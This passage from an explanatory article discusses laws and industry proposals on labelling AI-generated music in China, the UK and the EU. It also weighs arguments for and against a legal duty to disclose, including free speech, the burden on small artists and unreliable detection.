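- If there is no such metadata but the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

If a Chinese music service's detector worked, the uploader in the example could not hide the use of AI just by saying nothing. The three notices also show listeners how strong the evidence is, much as Spotify does with "AI Persona" and "Likely AI Persona". One gap is that a company running an AI generator may give a user a file without the visible or audible label if the user accepts responsibility for adding it, though the company must keep a record for at least six months. China's internet regulator made missing labels one of the targets of a 2025 campaign against the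 misuse of AI. It is not publicly known whether the regulator has punished anyone over an AI-generated singer.

The United Kingdom has no law requiring labels on AI-generated music. In a consultation that began in December 2024, the government favored clear labels in principle but acknowledged technical difficulties. General consumer law prohibits misleading statements and omissions by traders, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court. It is not known to have used this power in a case involving AI-generated music.

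British copyright law favours the uploader more than American law does. It protects computer-generated musical works and treats the person who made the arrangements for creating them as the author. Recordings belong to their producer, with no requirement of human creativity. The government has consulted on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works.

### What parliaments and music bodies have asked for

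In a January 2024 resolution, the European Parliament called for labels on purely AI-generated music and for streaming services to make their recommendation algorithms transparent. It also criticized schemes in which musicians accept lower royalties in return for visibility. The resolution was not binding, and Article 50 of the AI Act took up only part of it. The Act does not require streaming services to label tracks that they promote because of their lower cost.

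After the Velvet Sundown affair, the British record industry's trade body, the BPI, and the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters, called for clear labels on AI-generated music. On July 10, 2026, eight organizations, including IFPI, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, proposed two voluntary labels for use worldwide. A recording is "AI-Generated" if AI produced all or the primary portion of its creative elements, such as the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. It is "AI-Assisted" if people made most of it, including the lead vocal and the main instruments, but used generative AI for some expressive elements. The labels do not cover AI-written lyrics.

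According to Music Business Worldwide's report on the proposal, Suno said artists and platforms should ultimately decide. The Digital Media Association, which represents Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube, welcomed the prospect of better information but did not say whether its members would use the labels.

The proposal's backers say it will help companies comply with different countries' laws, but its "AI-Assisted" label shows "ai" in lowercase, while the EU's code of practice calls for capital letters. A band that had to label an AI-generated backing singer in Europe might therefore need a second label.

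The threshold also produces some strange results. For Randy Travis's 2024 song, his team put the AI copy of his voice over another singer's recording. Because the lead vocal is AI-generated, the song would apparently carry the same label as one made by typing a single sentence into Suno. The label would be accurate about the vocal, but listeners would learn little from it about how much work people had done.

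### Arguments for and against a legal duty

The best argument for a legal duty to disclose is that voluntary disclosure puts honest uploaders at a disadvantage, as Spotify's AI Persona badge does. If everyone had to disclose and the law was enforced, that disadvantage would shrink. A law would also come closer to giving the large majority of respondents to Deezer's surveys the AI labels they said they want.

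Venable argues that disclosure is necessary but cannot stop bad actors, who "will not reliably self-report". This is a good argument against relying on uploaders, but a weaker one against the duty on generators to mark their output. Suno can mark every song automatically, including songs by people who intend to hide their use of AI. The marks would still mostly catch casual users, since determined ones can remove or avoid them.

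In the United States, a legal duty would also raise a free-speech problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts allow laws that require businesses to include plain, factual information in advertising to prevent deception, if the burden is reasonable. Songs get stronger protection than advertising because they are artistic expression. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes that also required labels on parodies. A rule that every song must carry an AI label would probably face a similar challenge. A rule against presenting an invented person as real in order to sell music would be easier to defend, since it targets a false claim about a product.

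Small artists would bear much of the burden of disclosure. A record company can hire someone to track which parts of a song involved AI, but a teenager releasing songs from a bedroom would have to work out several countries' rules alone. Disclosure can also reduce trust in musicians even when AI did very little. Venable warns that identity checks could exclude legitimate creators, and these would include musicians with good reasons to stay anonymous. The European rule eases the burden by exempting people who don't regularly earn money from their music and by capping small businesses' fines, but the low cap also makes the rule easy for dishonest uploaders to ignore.

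Unreliable detection is a more serious objection, because enforcing a law requires evidence. A streaming service that wrongly stops recommending a musician can correct the mistake, but a regulator relying on the same software would be accusing the musician of breaking the law. Garina notes that the EU's code does not yet treat forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked files, as reliable enough. The burden of proof should therefore be on the authority, and a detector's score should lead to an investigation, not directly to a fine.

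The unclear threshold matters most for AI-assisted music. The EU's test is whether content would falsely appear authentic, the music organizations' test is whether AI produced the primary portion, and Tidal bans only songs made wholly with AI. A song with a human singer and a generated string section could be covered by one rule but not the others. The invented singer in the example is a much easier case because both her voice and her photographs are artificial.

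A duty based on who performed a recording, instead of the technology used, would avoid much of this difficulty. It could forbid uploaders and suppliers to publish a false identity for the performer, while letting musicians use a pseudonym or say nothing about themselves. It would cover the invented singer's photographs and biography, and also Ekfat's made-up conservatory education, which an AI label would not have revealed. Listeners would still not know how a track with an honest but empty profile was made, so people who want to avoid AI-generated music would need the marks in the file and a service willing to read them.
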